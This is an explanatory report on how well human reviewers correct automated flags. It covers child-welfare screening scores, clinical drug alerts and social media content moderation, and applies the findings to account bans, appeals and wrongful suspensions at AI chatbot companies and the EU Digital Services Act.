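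The county later discovered that the tool had given some families the wrong scores because its database searches sometimes returned zero when the family had a history. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who analysed 11,802 reports, recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. They counted it as a good sign if decisions matched the corrected score better than the one shown on the screen. They also checked whether the families social workers visited turned out to need services.

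Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions about the underscored cases were usually reasonable, as social workers offered services to more than half of the underscored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked as needing a supervisor's approval to close, compared with 66% of all cases with that mark, so they only partly resisted the mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later analysis of 23,626 reports, found hints of automation bias in these cases. Workers seemed more likely to investigate a family with a wrong mark than a similar family without one, and these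 investigations seemed less likely to find a need for services. The evidence is weak because there were only 41 such cases.

Fogliato and colleagues also found that the fault was more likely to affect some kinds of family than others, so the families scored too low may have been visibly worse off than their corrected scores implied. If so, call workers may have noticed a family's problems without suspecting the score. The social workers' findings still suggest that the extra investigations were worthwhile. But nobody visited the families whom call workers screened out, so their outcomes are missing here too.

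The workers had good reasons to disagree with the tool. They had heard what the caller said, and they could check the family's records and see the history that the tool had read as zero. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to interpret those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff who had only worked with the score would do as well. A chatbot company might have the same worry about reviewers who have only read accounts with a classifier's result attached.

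Restoring a flagged account is more like closing a high-scoring case than investigating a low-scoring one. The evidence from Allegheny County is strong that people can notice danger the software missed, but there is much less evidence that they can recognize its false alarms.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe a drug that might interact badly with another, or that the patient may be allergic to, and they can usually override the warning. At two Saudi hospitals, doctors and other staff overrode 95% of more than 4.4 million alerts, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. For over a third of all alerts, nobody recorded a reason.

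A high override rate may mean that doctors are careless or that the alerts are bad. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts from primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and prescribers accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68%) appropriate. The others exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure. Because these prescribers overrode alerts most often, prescribers in general may have done better.

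The alerts were much worse in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, which reviewed 382 alerts from hospital records and found only 28, about 7%, clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all 382 without reading them would have been right about 93% of the time. The study covered only 20 medicines, chosen because doctors often overrode their alerts, so alerts as a whole were probably better.

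Frequent false alarms may also make doctors worse at recognising the real ones. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to interaction alerts, and note that researchers often blame alert fatigue when clinicians don't accept the alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians click past a warning that could have prevented harm. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers most often found fault with overrides of drug allergy alerts, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock.

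Making overrides harder seems to reduce them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its alerts into three levels. The system stopped 97% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered only a reminder. The hospital treated some types of problem as more serious than others, so the difficulty of overriding an alert does not explain the whole difference. A chatbot company could similarly let one reviewer dismiss a flag for spam but require a second signature to lift a ban for planning violence. In Allegheny County, however, requiring a supervisor's approval may have discouraged good overrides as well as bad ones.

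In these studies, unlike the bail study, an override counted as correct if researchers who later read the patient's record judged the doctor's decision reasonable, whether or not the patient came to harm. OpenAI's internal experts could grade restorations this way without waiting for rare disasters, though they might miss the same things as the first reviewer.

### When overrides help

People tend to correct software well when they have relevant information that it lacks. The hotline workers could see records that the tool had misread. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also received contextual information about the patient.

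Extra information does not by itself make people better at overruling an algorithm. All the bail judges received reports with details that the score ignored, such as a defendant's homelessness or signs of mental illness, and most of them still did worse than the score. Angelova and colleagues cite similar failures in other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees, and most doctors who departed from guidelines on irregular heartbeat had no good medical reason to. People need to know which extra facts predict the outcome, which is hard to learn if they rarely find out how their decisions turned out.

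Account review probably resembles the bail decisions most closely. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and they were predicting what a stranger would do. If anything, the reviewer's job is harder, because a judge's report includes the defendant's criminal record and home address, while OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to information about the user. But the bail algorithm used only a few facts about each defendant, and a reviewer who reads whole conversations may notice much more than such a score could reflect.

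Doctors, like reviewers, face many false alarms, but doctors can examine the patient and ask questions. The hotline workers are the most encouraging example but perhaps the least similar, because each of their cases began with a call from someone worried about a child. Most flagged accounts have no such person raising a concern. In Doe's case, OpenAI heard from such a person only after it had restored the account.

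A reviewer who reads only the messages the classifier has already scored is much like the people judging hotel reviews. An override is more likely to be right when the reviewer has new information, such as the rest of the conversation, a report from a frightened former partner, or a novelist's manuscript that explains the questions about guns. A company could therefore ask reviewers to record the new fact that justified restoring each account, and recheck the cases where the only reason was that the flagged messages seemed harmless.

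## Error, speed and incentives in content moderation work

Content moderators at social media companies decide whether posts that software or users report break the rules. Of the people who check software's judgments, they probably do the work most like account review. Journalists, academics and courts have examined content moderation for more than a decade, so outsiders know much more about it than about how reviewers read flagged chats. Moderators often disagree about what breaks the rules, and many work under targets that reward quick answers.

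### How often moderators are wrong

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that the company's moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a report for New York University's business school, applied that rate to the three million items that users and software reported each day and estimated 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate assumes that moderators reviewed every item, so it is too high if software settled some of the reports alone.

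A worse figure comes from the news organisation ProPublica, which in 2017 asked readers for posts they thought Facebook had judged wrongly. Barrett recounts that it received more than 900 and asked Facebook to explain 49 of them. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 of the 49, or 45%. Because readers had picked posts they thought were misjudged, this rate doesn't show how often moderators make mistakes on ordinary cases.

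Meta, Facebook's parent company, said in January 2025 that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats that estimate and says the company then halved its mistakes in the US. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, a measure it calls "enforcement precision".

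These newer figures are weak evidence about moderators because they cover removals by software as well as by people, and Meta credits the improvement to more targeted use of automation. They also leave out harmful posts that stayed up, so a company could raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Meta says that harmful content remained about as common as before in most categories. It measured more bullying on Facebook and more violent content on both services, but attributes these increases largely to changes in how it trains reviewers and labels samples.

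Applying "one in ten" to violence flags would be a mistake. According to *BAN-PL* (2023), 49% of the content that users reported on the Polish site Wykop.pl broke no rule, so moderators there see a fairly even mix of violations and permitted content. In the invented service, only 90 of the 10,090 flagged users are dangerous. A reviewer who got a tenth of all the flagged cases wrong would make about 1,009 mistakes, which could include all 90 dangerous users or none.

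### How often moderators disagree

To calculate an error rate, somebody has to know the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the same item to several people and measuring how often they agree. They usually report a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each uphold half of all bans at random, they will agree half the time. If they instead agree on 80% of cases, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement.

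When three Wykop moderators judged the same set of tweets, their agreement score was 0.59. *BAN-PL* notes that higher agreement could have been expected from people with the same training and rules, though in their daily work they can also see a post's context. On Wykop, five moderators judge each reported item independently, and the majority decides.

Reddit's volunteer moderators leave better records than paid reviewers do. *Venire* (2024) summarises two studies in which moderators judged comments from large discussion forums. They disagreed with each other on 23% of comments in one study and 13% in the other. In both studies, their judgments differed from what moderators had decided on the site in more than a quarter of cases.

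*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven decisions belonged to a case in which one moderator, human or automated, had contradicted another. Disagreement is probably more common than this, because a case counted as disputed only if a second moderator acted on it. Disputes were more common over trolling and other behaviour where the user's intention is hard to judge than over spam and formatting. This may be the most relevant finding for AI companies, because reviewers of violent chats also have to judge intention.

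In disputed cases where a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, the person had usually restored something the bot removed. When two people disagreed, the one who reversed the decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators. That may be right, but 51 days is a small difference, and senior moderators may feel freer to overrule people. The researchers treated the final decision as correct, so their data can't show who was right.

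Clear rules improve agreement between reviewers only to a degree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers judged posts that Facebook had removed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.37 when they gave their personal opinions and 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral averaged 0.47 across languages.

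The hate speech study also shows that a high rate of agreement can hide disagreement about rare violations. Annotators looking for scams gave the same answer more than 97% of the time, but their average kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, partly because scams were so rare. If two account reviewers each upheld 1% of bans, they would agree on at least 98% of cases even if they never upheld the same ban. A company that reported only raw agreement between its violence reviewers could make them look far more consistent than they are.

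Experts using a graded scale may do better. Three psychiatrists in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) independently sorted posts into four levels of suicide risk. Each pair differed on only two or three posts out of 20, and never by more than one level. But 20 posts is a very small sample, and a one-level difference could still decide whether a company calls for help.

### Seconds per decision

In 2017, Christopher Gray joined CPL Resources, a Dublin contractor that moderated posts for Facebook. He told Barrett that CPL expected him to spend 30 to 60 seconds on each item, which meant 600 to 800 in an eight-hour shift. When the queue of items awaiting a decision backed up, he would "blast through" 1,000. Facebook says that its contractors do not enforce quotas and encourage reviewers to take as much time as they need.

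Valera Zaicev, another CPL moderator, first worked in Facebook's own building on posts from the former Soviet republics. His target was 60 to 80 items a day, and Facebook's specialists were nearby to advise him. CPL then moved him to another building and raised the target to 350, and his average time per item fell from about seven minutes to under a minute and a half. Zaicev says quality declined, and that moderators under this kind of pressure typically leave up posts that perhaps should come down. However, he lost his expert colleagues at the same time, so his experience doesn't isolate the effect of speed. He was also considering suing Facebook and CPL.

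Similar pressure can push moderators towards removing too much. For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), these moderators routinely received about 1,500 items per shift, leaving 15 to 20 seconds for each. They commonly chose whichever decision took the least time.

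For *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), researchers watched some moderators work by screen-share. The paper describes a moderator whose software required two steps to remove a post but four to make it less visible. She skipped posts that needed four steps, so impersonations, for example, often stayed up until someone else dealt with them. A supervisor told another moderator to remove every word the software had highlighted in yellow from a profile, and she did so without considering the context. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common such behaviour is, but direct observation makes the examples more convincing than recollections would be.

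Hurried reviewers may become too harsh or too lenient depending on which decision takes fewer clicks. If an account reviewer can dismiss a flag with one click but must write a summary to escalate it, a tired reviewer will probably dismiss more flags. Outsiders don't know how many steps each decision takes at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Software can also speed up the work by showing reviewers less of the material. Contractors who screened videos for a large Silicon Valley company told an interviewer in 2012 that they usually judged a video from 30 or 40 still images. One reviewed 1,500 to 2,000 videos a day and by the end needed two or three seconds for each. Another was glad that the images had no sound, because screams and crying upset him more than blood did. Summaries of violent chats might also spare account reviewers some distress, but they could leave out the sentence that shows what the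 user intends.

### Agreeing with the auditor

Companies try to prevent careless work by having auditors recheck moderators' decisions. Barrett reports that Facebook generally set its contractors a goal of 98% accuracy. A moderator also had to choose the reason for each decision from a long menu, and the right decision with the wrong reason counted as an error. Gray and his former colleague Sean Burke say CPL dismissed them, citing scores that had slipped to the mid-90s.

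Such a score measures agreement with an auditor, who may be wrong. Gray once deleted a picture of a limp baby with an adult's foot on its chest, because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor saw too little evidence that the baby was dead, marked the decision as an error and restored the picture.

Moderators could dispute these marks. Clifford Jeudy, who worked at a site in Tampa run by the contractor Cognizant, estimates that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned. At that rate, a failing score of 94% would rise to 98%, enough to meet the goal. If his estimate is roughly right, a moderator's score depended heavily on their willingness to argue. Another former moderator in Tampa said the disputes occasionally ended in fist fights. Cognizant said it investigated all complaints of workplace violence thoroughly.

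Wykop's moderators agreed with each other on only about 80% of tweets, well below the 98% that moderators may be expected to reach, but most items in an ordinary queue are probably easier than those tweets. Scores could also rise without better decisions if auditors who can see the first decision tend to accept it, or if moderators learn to predict what the auditor will say.

An account reviewer could face the same temptation. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a user is dangerous, and expects an auditor who reads only the flagged messages to clear the user. A 20% chance of serious violence may well justify keeping the ban, but the reviewer would probably lose a mark for keeping it. OpenAI's experts check its reviewers' work too. Their checks would be more informative if the experts judged the account before learning the reviewer's decision.

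### Contractors, languages and trauma

In 2020 about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, most of them employed by contractors. Sarah Roberts, a content moderation scholar at UCLA, told Barrett that outsourcing lets companies "achieve plausible deniability". Arun Chandra, the Facebook vice president who then ran these operations, said it lets the company hire people fluent in dozens of languages, work in nearly every time zone and move staff quickly in a crisis. Barrett thinks Facebook could get the same coverage by employing moderators directly. Outsourcing was still normal in 2025, when TBIJ (2025), a British investigative newsroom, described low pay, "gruelling targets" and little psychological support.

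Even with contractors, Facebook lacked moderators who could read much of what its users wrote. Its moderators understood more than 50 languages between them, while the platform supported more than 100, and they used translation software for the rest. The consequences were worst in Myanmar, where Facebook had at most a few moderators who spoke Burmese while the military and its allies were driving out the Rohingya minority. The company at first ignored warnings from local groups. It later said it had arranged the hiring of more than 100 Burmese-speaking moderators. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, told Barrett that the company had been slow to identify such problems.

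Reviewers may need local knowledge as well as the language. Zaicev said his supervisors at CPL did not know the slurs, political tensions or terrorist organisations of the countries whose posts his team reviewed. AI translation has improved a lot since then, but a reviewer in San Francisco could still miss a threat in local slang or fail to recognise the name of a school.

The work has also harmed some moderators. Gray and Burke say doctors diagnosed them with post-traumatic stress disorder after months of watching killings and child abuse. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of more than 10,000 American moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. Accenture, another contractor, asked moderators to sign a form acknowledging that the job could lead to the disorder. It said there was no penalty for refusing, and described its support for staff as "industry-leading".

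There is much less evidence that distress makes moderators less accurate. Bloomberg News reported that many moderators at an Accenture site in Texas tried to pay as little attention as possible, for instance by streaming films while they worked. One of the Silicon Valley contractors said the job took "a certain level of apathy". For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals, the staff who deal with harmful behaviour on online services, and they argue that emotion is an essential asset in this work. If so, a reviewer who has gone numb might be slower to notice that a user's tone has changed.

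Chatbot reviewers mostly read text, which is probably less traumatic than watching video. They may suffer more from the decisions than from the reading. *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession* (Skeadas, Louie and Roberts, 2026) discusses moral injury, the distress that comes from acting against one's conscience or failing to act on it. An investigator who wanted to call the police and was overruled could plausibly feel this distress after a shooting. An investigator who was overruled a few times might also stop making such recommendations. Nobody has published evidence of either effect at an AI company.

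UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* proposes strict limits on how long moderators look at harmful material and an end to productivity targets for the worst of it. For violent chats, dropping the targets would make sense for accuracy alone, because serious cases are few enough to read slowly.

### Accounts that matter to the company

Companies that employ moderators also have reasons to care who posted something. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal revealed the scale of cross-check, a Facebook system that shielded millions of prominent users from ordinary enforcement. Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program* quotes the newspaper's finding that the system had "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the rules. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta said it built the system to avoid wrongly removing content.

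Meta's cross-check program gives posts by listed users extra review to avoid removing them by mistake, which is a reasonable purpose. Meta was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million daily mistakes, and some would have silenced journalists or politicians. But the Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that Meta created and funds, concluded in December 2022 that cross-check seemed designed mainly to serve the company's business. When Meta's system identified a violation by a listed user, the post stayed up while further reviewers considered it. This took more than five days on average, the period when most people would see the post. Meta didn't show the board that it tracked whether these extra reviews made its decisions more accurate.

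Meta's cross-check program gave listed users extra chances to be cleared, but it added no way to catch harmful posts that the first check had missed. Letting either of two reviewers restore an account is lenient in the same way. The Oversight Board recommended that Meta remove or hide the most serious violations during further review. A chatbot company could likewise keep an account suspended during a second review if the flag concerned violence.

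The board also wanted decisions about content with human rights or public interest implications to be free of business considerations, and the team in charge to be independent of public policy staff. Meta accepted this only in part. It replied that business considerations "will always be inherent" to its operations, but that it has safeguards against bias and no single team determines the outcome. Its public policy staff advise on difficult cases but report separately from the team that manages the list. Separate reporting lines are only a partial answer because, as the company acknowledges, all its teams ultimately answer to the same leadership. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits allege that OpenAI's public affairs staff went beyond giving advice and overruled the company's investigators, which OpenAI denies.

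Meta had begun to change cross-check before the board reported. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* explains that from 2020 the company ranked most cases by the risk of a wrongful removal, considering how sensitive the account was, how serious the alleged violation was and how severe the penalty would be. In late 2021 it also began selecting some posts for extra review because of their content, regardless of who wrote them.

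Informal favours can have a similar effect. When popular channels that earned advertising revenue broke the rules, contractors at the Silicon Valley video company sometimes referred the violation to the policy team, which would talk to the channel's owner instead of imposing the usual penalty. One contractor said the videos still came down and the company bent its rules only slightly.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a list like Meta's. Fear of losing a customer is also unlikely to be why OpenAI restored the user's account in Doe's case. The user paid for a Pro subscription, but one subscription is worth very little to OpenAI. That fear might matter more if the flagged user worked at a business with thousands of paid accounts, particularly if the business complained.

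Bad publicity can lead a company to remove content or to restore it. In 2013 Facebook first defended jokes about rape, then removed them after feminists protested and large companies threatened to withdraw advertising. In 2016 it removed a famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing an explosion in the Vietnam War, then restored it after a public outcry. A contractor said managers at the video company changed the rules only when there was a legal or public relations problem. They allowed al-Qaeda's videos until a newspaper wrote about them.

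The public could see all of these decisions, but chats are private, so complaints come mainly from banned users. Until 2026, this probably made leniency safer for a chatbot company's reputation. After Tumbler Ridge, executives may worry more about one missed threat than about complaints from a hundred wrongly banned novelists. Neither concern helps reviewers distinguish novelists from users who pose a real threat.

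### How far the comparison goes

A moderator can read most posts in full, but an account reviewer often can't read a whole account. A thousand messages averaging 100 words would take nearly seven hours to read at an ordinary speed. In ten minutes, a reviewer could read about 25 of them.

Account reviewers must therefore rely on software to choose what they read. Moderators in the Indian study relied on it too, and the tools that queued posts often separated each post from the surrounding conversation. This finding probably applies to AI companies and may matter more there, because evidence of a plan can be scattered over months of chats.

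However, a chat can reveal much more about intention than a post. A moderator who sees "I'm going to kill him" under a football video has little evidence of whether the commenter means it. Someone reading a chat may find that the user has asked about the victim's working hours, or that the victim is a character in a story. Account reviewers might therefore agree more often than Reddit's moderators do, provided they find the relevant passage. Nobody outside the companies has measured how often they agree.

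The findings about scores and shortcuts probably also apply to chatbot review, because they depend on how managers organise the work rather than on what reviewers read. Any reviewer whose job depends on matching an auditor has a reason to guess the auditor's answer. But it is conjecture that chatbot reviewers face anything like 15 seconds per item or a 98% target. OpenAI describes a small trained team, which sounds more like Zaicev's first job than his second.

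Meta says that in one test its newest language models detected celebrity impersonations better than its existing software and human reviewers did. It plans to use such models more widely over the next few years and have people concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult cases. If AI companies do the same, their reviewers will see fewer easy cases, and will probably disagree more often even if their judgment is as good as before.

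## What AI companies publish about bans, appeals and wrongful suspensions

Social media companies publish detailed figures on removals and appeals, partly because European law requires it. AI companies publish much less. Anthropic releases worldwide totals for bans and appeals, but OpenAI does not. Much of the evidence about OpenAI's wrongful suspensions comes from short status notices and complaints on its user forum.

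### Anthropic's totals

Every six months Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned, how many users appealed and how many appeals it granted. The figures for the first two periods below come from Anthropic (2025) and an August update (Anthropic, 2025), and those for the last from Anthropic (2026). For late 2025, the appeal figures come from Anthropic, and the number of bans comes from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, which quotes the company's website. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its counts.

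| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals granted | Share of bans appealed | Share of appeals granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

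Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have introduced a detection rule that caught many harmless users, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or it may have restored a large group of accounts after finding a single mistake. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic does not break down bans or appeals by reason. The later totals may also cover more kinds of ban. The two 2025 pages mention only usage policy violations, while the later ones add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries.

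Neither percentage measures how often Anthropic bans people wrongly. If it decided every appeal correctly in the first half of 2026, it wrongly banned at least the 42,000 users who won their appeals, or 0.4% of all the accounts it banned. If we also assume that users who never appealed were innocent as often as those who did, the total rises to about 1.2 million, or 11%. The true figure probably lies between the two, because an innocent user is presumably more likely to appeal than a spammer with many disposable accounts, though some innocent users will open another account instead of appealing.

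Anthropic must get some appeals wrong. It may have turned down some harmless users and restored some dangerous ones. If a company wrongly restores a dangerous user, as Doe alleges OpenAI did, the restoration counts in its statistics as a corrected mistake. A low success rate for appeals is just as ambiguous. It could mean that the company rarely bans the wrong people or that its reviewers rarely admit when it does.

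### What OpenAI and the other companies count

OpenAI's transparency page covers government requests and child safety but doesn't give the number of bans or appeals. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for non-content information, such as account details, as well as 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests.

OpenAI publishes figures on its moderation in the European Union in spreadsheets that accompany its yearly report under the Digital Services Act. The figures are hard to turn into rates because OpenAI counts two actions when it hides an item and also closes the account behind it. It also counts warnings as suspensions, so dividing appeals by suspensions would probably underestimate how often suspended users appeal.

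Google, Meta, X and Microsoft's LinkedIn file similar reports. Maynard's *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* combines such reports from 30 very large services for the second half of 2025. The reports cover established products such as Facebook, though, and a reversal rate for Facebook posts would reveal little about Meta's chatbot. No comparable worldwide counts of bans and appeals seem to be public for Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI or xAI's Grok.

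### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 OpenAI suspended an undisclosed number of users by mistake. OpenAI wrote on its status page that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", but did not explain the issue. According to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a monitoring service's copy of the notices, the incident lasted under three hours and was rated "minor". OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed their owners.

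OpenAI probably reversed these suspensions in bulk, since reviewers could hardly have examined many accounts individually in that time. Such restorations might not appear in a count of successful appeals.

Some users did not get their accounts back. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked about a recent bug, and OpenAI's support staff confirmed a "known issue" and told anyone still locked out to open a ticket. *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (Madbaron, 2026) claims that users who waited got their accounts back, while those who appealed at once and lost stayed banned. Madbaron believed that no human had read the appeal.

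An OpenAI staff member replied that the company had banned Madbaron the day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. He dated the mass suspension to Sunday 5 July, but he probably meant Friday 5 June, since Madbaron remembered the ban happening on a Thursday.

If the staff member was right, Madbaron's ban may have had nothing to do with the fault, but the staff member's description of the appeals process is still worrying. He said that once OpenAI has made a final decision on an appeal, support staff cannot reverse it or start a second review. If so, a wrongly suspended user who appealed before engineers found the fault could end up worse off than one who did nothing. The company itself can reopen such cases, as it did with Doe's a day after ruling out further appeals.

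### Disputed bans for cyber abuse

Later in June, a second group of users complained about sudden bans in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a thread on the same forum. The first of these users was a security specialist who lost access on 25 June despite having OpenAI's approval for cybersecurity work. Staff replied that they were investigating. OpenAI later restored the account and apologized, but the paid subscription was gone.

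It admitted the mistake by email, in the same words OpenAI had used to the user in Doe's case. The wording is therefore almost certainly a template, and does not show why a reviewer changed either decision.

Another developer in the thread said that OpenAI had banned him for "Cyber Abuse" while he was using its official coding tools, and had rejected his appeal within ten minutes. He took the speed as proof that a bot had decided the appeal. The speed suggests automation, because a person would have had to reach the case almost immediately, but it doesn't prove it. OpenAI did not comment on his case in the thread, so the ban is disputed but not confirmed as a false positive.

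Some users blamed a fault in OpenAI's fraud detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its abuse and fraud prevention systems had wrongly limited how much some people could use Codex, its coding agent. Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #4954* (2026) dates that incident to 26–29 June. But the notice did not mention bans, so the timing is the main evidence that the bans and the incident were connected.

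Two other complaints suggest how such bans might arise. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes pasting in the CVs of people who test companies' defences by attacking them. A classifier could easily mistake a page of hacking terms for an attack. In *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, a doctoral student who studies the security of language models says that a specialist withdrew a warning but the account stayed closed. The student guesses that the specialist's decision conflicted with an earlier automatic one, but the specialist may have withdrawn the warning without deciding to lift the ban.

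A single flag can also affect people who did nothing suspicious. For some of its models, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold. The whole organisation may lose access if it has not given each of its users a separate identifier. If it has, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

These complaints can't show how common wrongful bans are, because people who were hacking may also claim to be innocent. The mass suspension that OpenAI admitted and the apology to the security specialist are stronger evidence.

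### When a person confirms the machine's mistake

Kashmir Hill's New York Times story *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father, identified only as Mark, who noticed in February 2021 that his toddler's penis was swollen. Mark photographed the swelling to track it, and his wife arranged an emergency video consultation for the next morning. A nurse asked them to send pictures for the doctor to review beforehand.

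Mark's phone automatically copied medical photos he had taken of his son to Google's servers. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that might be illegal, according to Gastaldo's *Google Deletes Dad's Account Over Medical Photos of Son* (2022). He lost his contacts, emails, photos and phone plan, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*.

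EFF, an American digital rights group, writes that Google employees examined the flagged photograph and then Mark's whole collection of pictures of family and friends. They did not overrule the software. The police also investigated. Max Frequency's *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), a blog post about Hill's story, quotes her account of the letter Mark received in December, which contained copies of search warrants for everything in his Google account, including his searches, location history and messages.

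The police concluded that there was "no crime committed". Mark sent their finding to Google, but Google refused to reinstate his account, even after The New York Times contacted the company. Police in Houston cleared another father whom Google had flagged.

The reviewers' first mistake is fairly easy to understand. The software had correctly detected a picture of a naked child, and the picture may not have shown that a nurse had asked for it. Looking through more family photographs would not necessarily have helped. The later refusal is much harder to defend. Google may have been unwilling to take any risk over child abuse, but by then it knew that investigators with far more evidence had found no crime, and that should have changed a reviewer's mind.

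Software can also correctly identify an illegal file but wrongly implicate the person who uploaded it. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes Mark Russo, an app developer who uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing it contained child abuse images. Google suspended his accounts and locked him out for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation. A reviewer who checked only whether the images were illegal would have correctly confirmed the flag, and Russo would still have been wrongly punished.

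### What European law requires

EFF accepts that Google has a right to decide which users it hosts. The EU's Digital Services Act limits how companies may use that right. Article 17 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they suspend or close an account because of information the user provided. They must state the facts they relied on, whether they used automation, and how the user can challenge the decision.

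Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the company free of charge. The company may not decide these complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. Automattic's *EU Number of Appeals* explains that the rule covers appeals from users whom a company penalises and from people whose reports it rejects.

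It is uncertain whether Article 20 covers bans from ChatGPT. If it does, OpenAI cannot let a bot alone reject an EU user's appeal. Article 20 applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that spread users' content to the public, but most ChatGPT conversations are private. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores what users type. They think it also has features of a platform, because users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs. On their reading, the duty to give reasons would apply to ChatGPT, but it is less clear that Article 20 would cover a ban over private chats.

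In its report for 2025, OpenAI cites Article 20 and says that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under it, but doesn't list them. On its general moderation page, OpenAI says it "may notify you with details and reasons", while Article 17 makes reasons compulsory where it applies. The ban notice in Doe's case gave a category of violation but didn't identify any messages.

The European Commission's designation of ChatGPT as a very large online search engine did not settle whether the complaint rule covers it. That rule is for platforms, and Tech Policy Press notes that the status of ChatGPT's ordinary chat function remains open. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) describes Brussels as grappling with how existing rules apply to AI services. The threshold for the extra duties that come with designation is 45 million monthly users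 in the EU, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT's search function averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

Anthropic said that its EU user numbers were well below 45 million in the six months to October 2025. That exempts it from the extra duties that begin at that threshold, but not from the ordinary rules for hosting services and platforms, if Claude counts as either.

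Even companies that the rules clearly cover often fail to follow them. KPMG compared auditors' reports on the largest services and found that the content moderation duties received the most negative opinions, with complaint handling among the worst.

### How often outside reviewers disagree with platforms

The Digital Services Act also lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots. In the year to March 2026, its staff saw the disputed content in 2,907 decisions and disagreed with the platform in 1,714 (59%), according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

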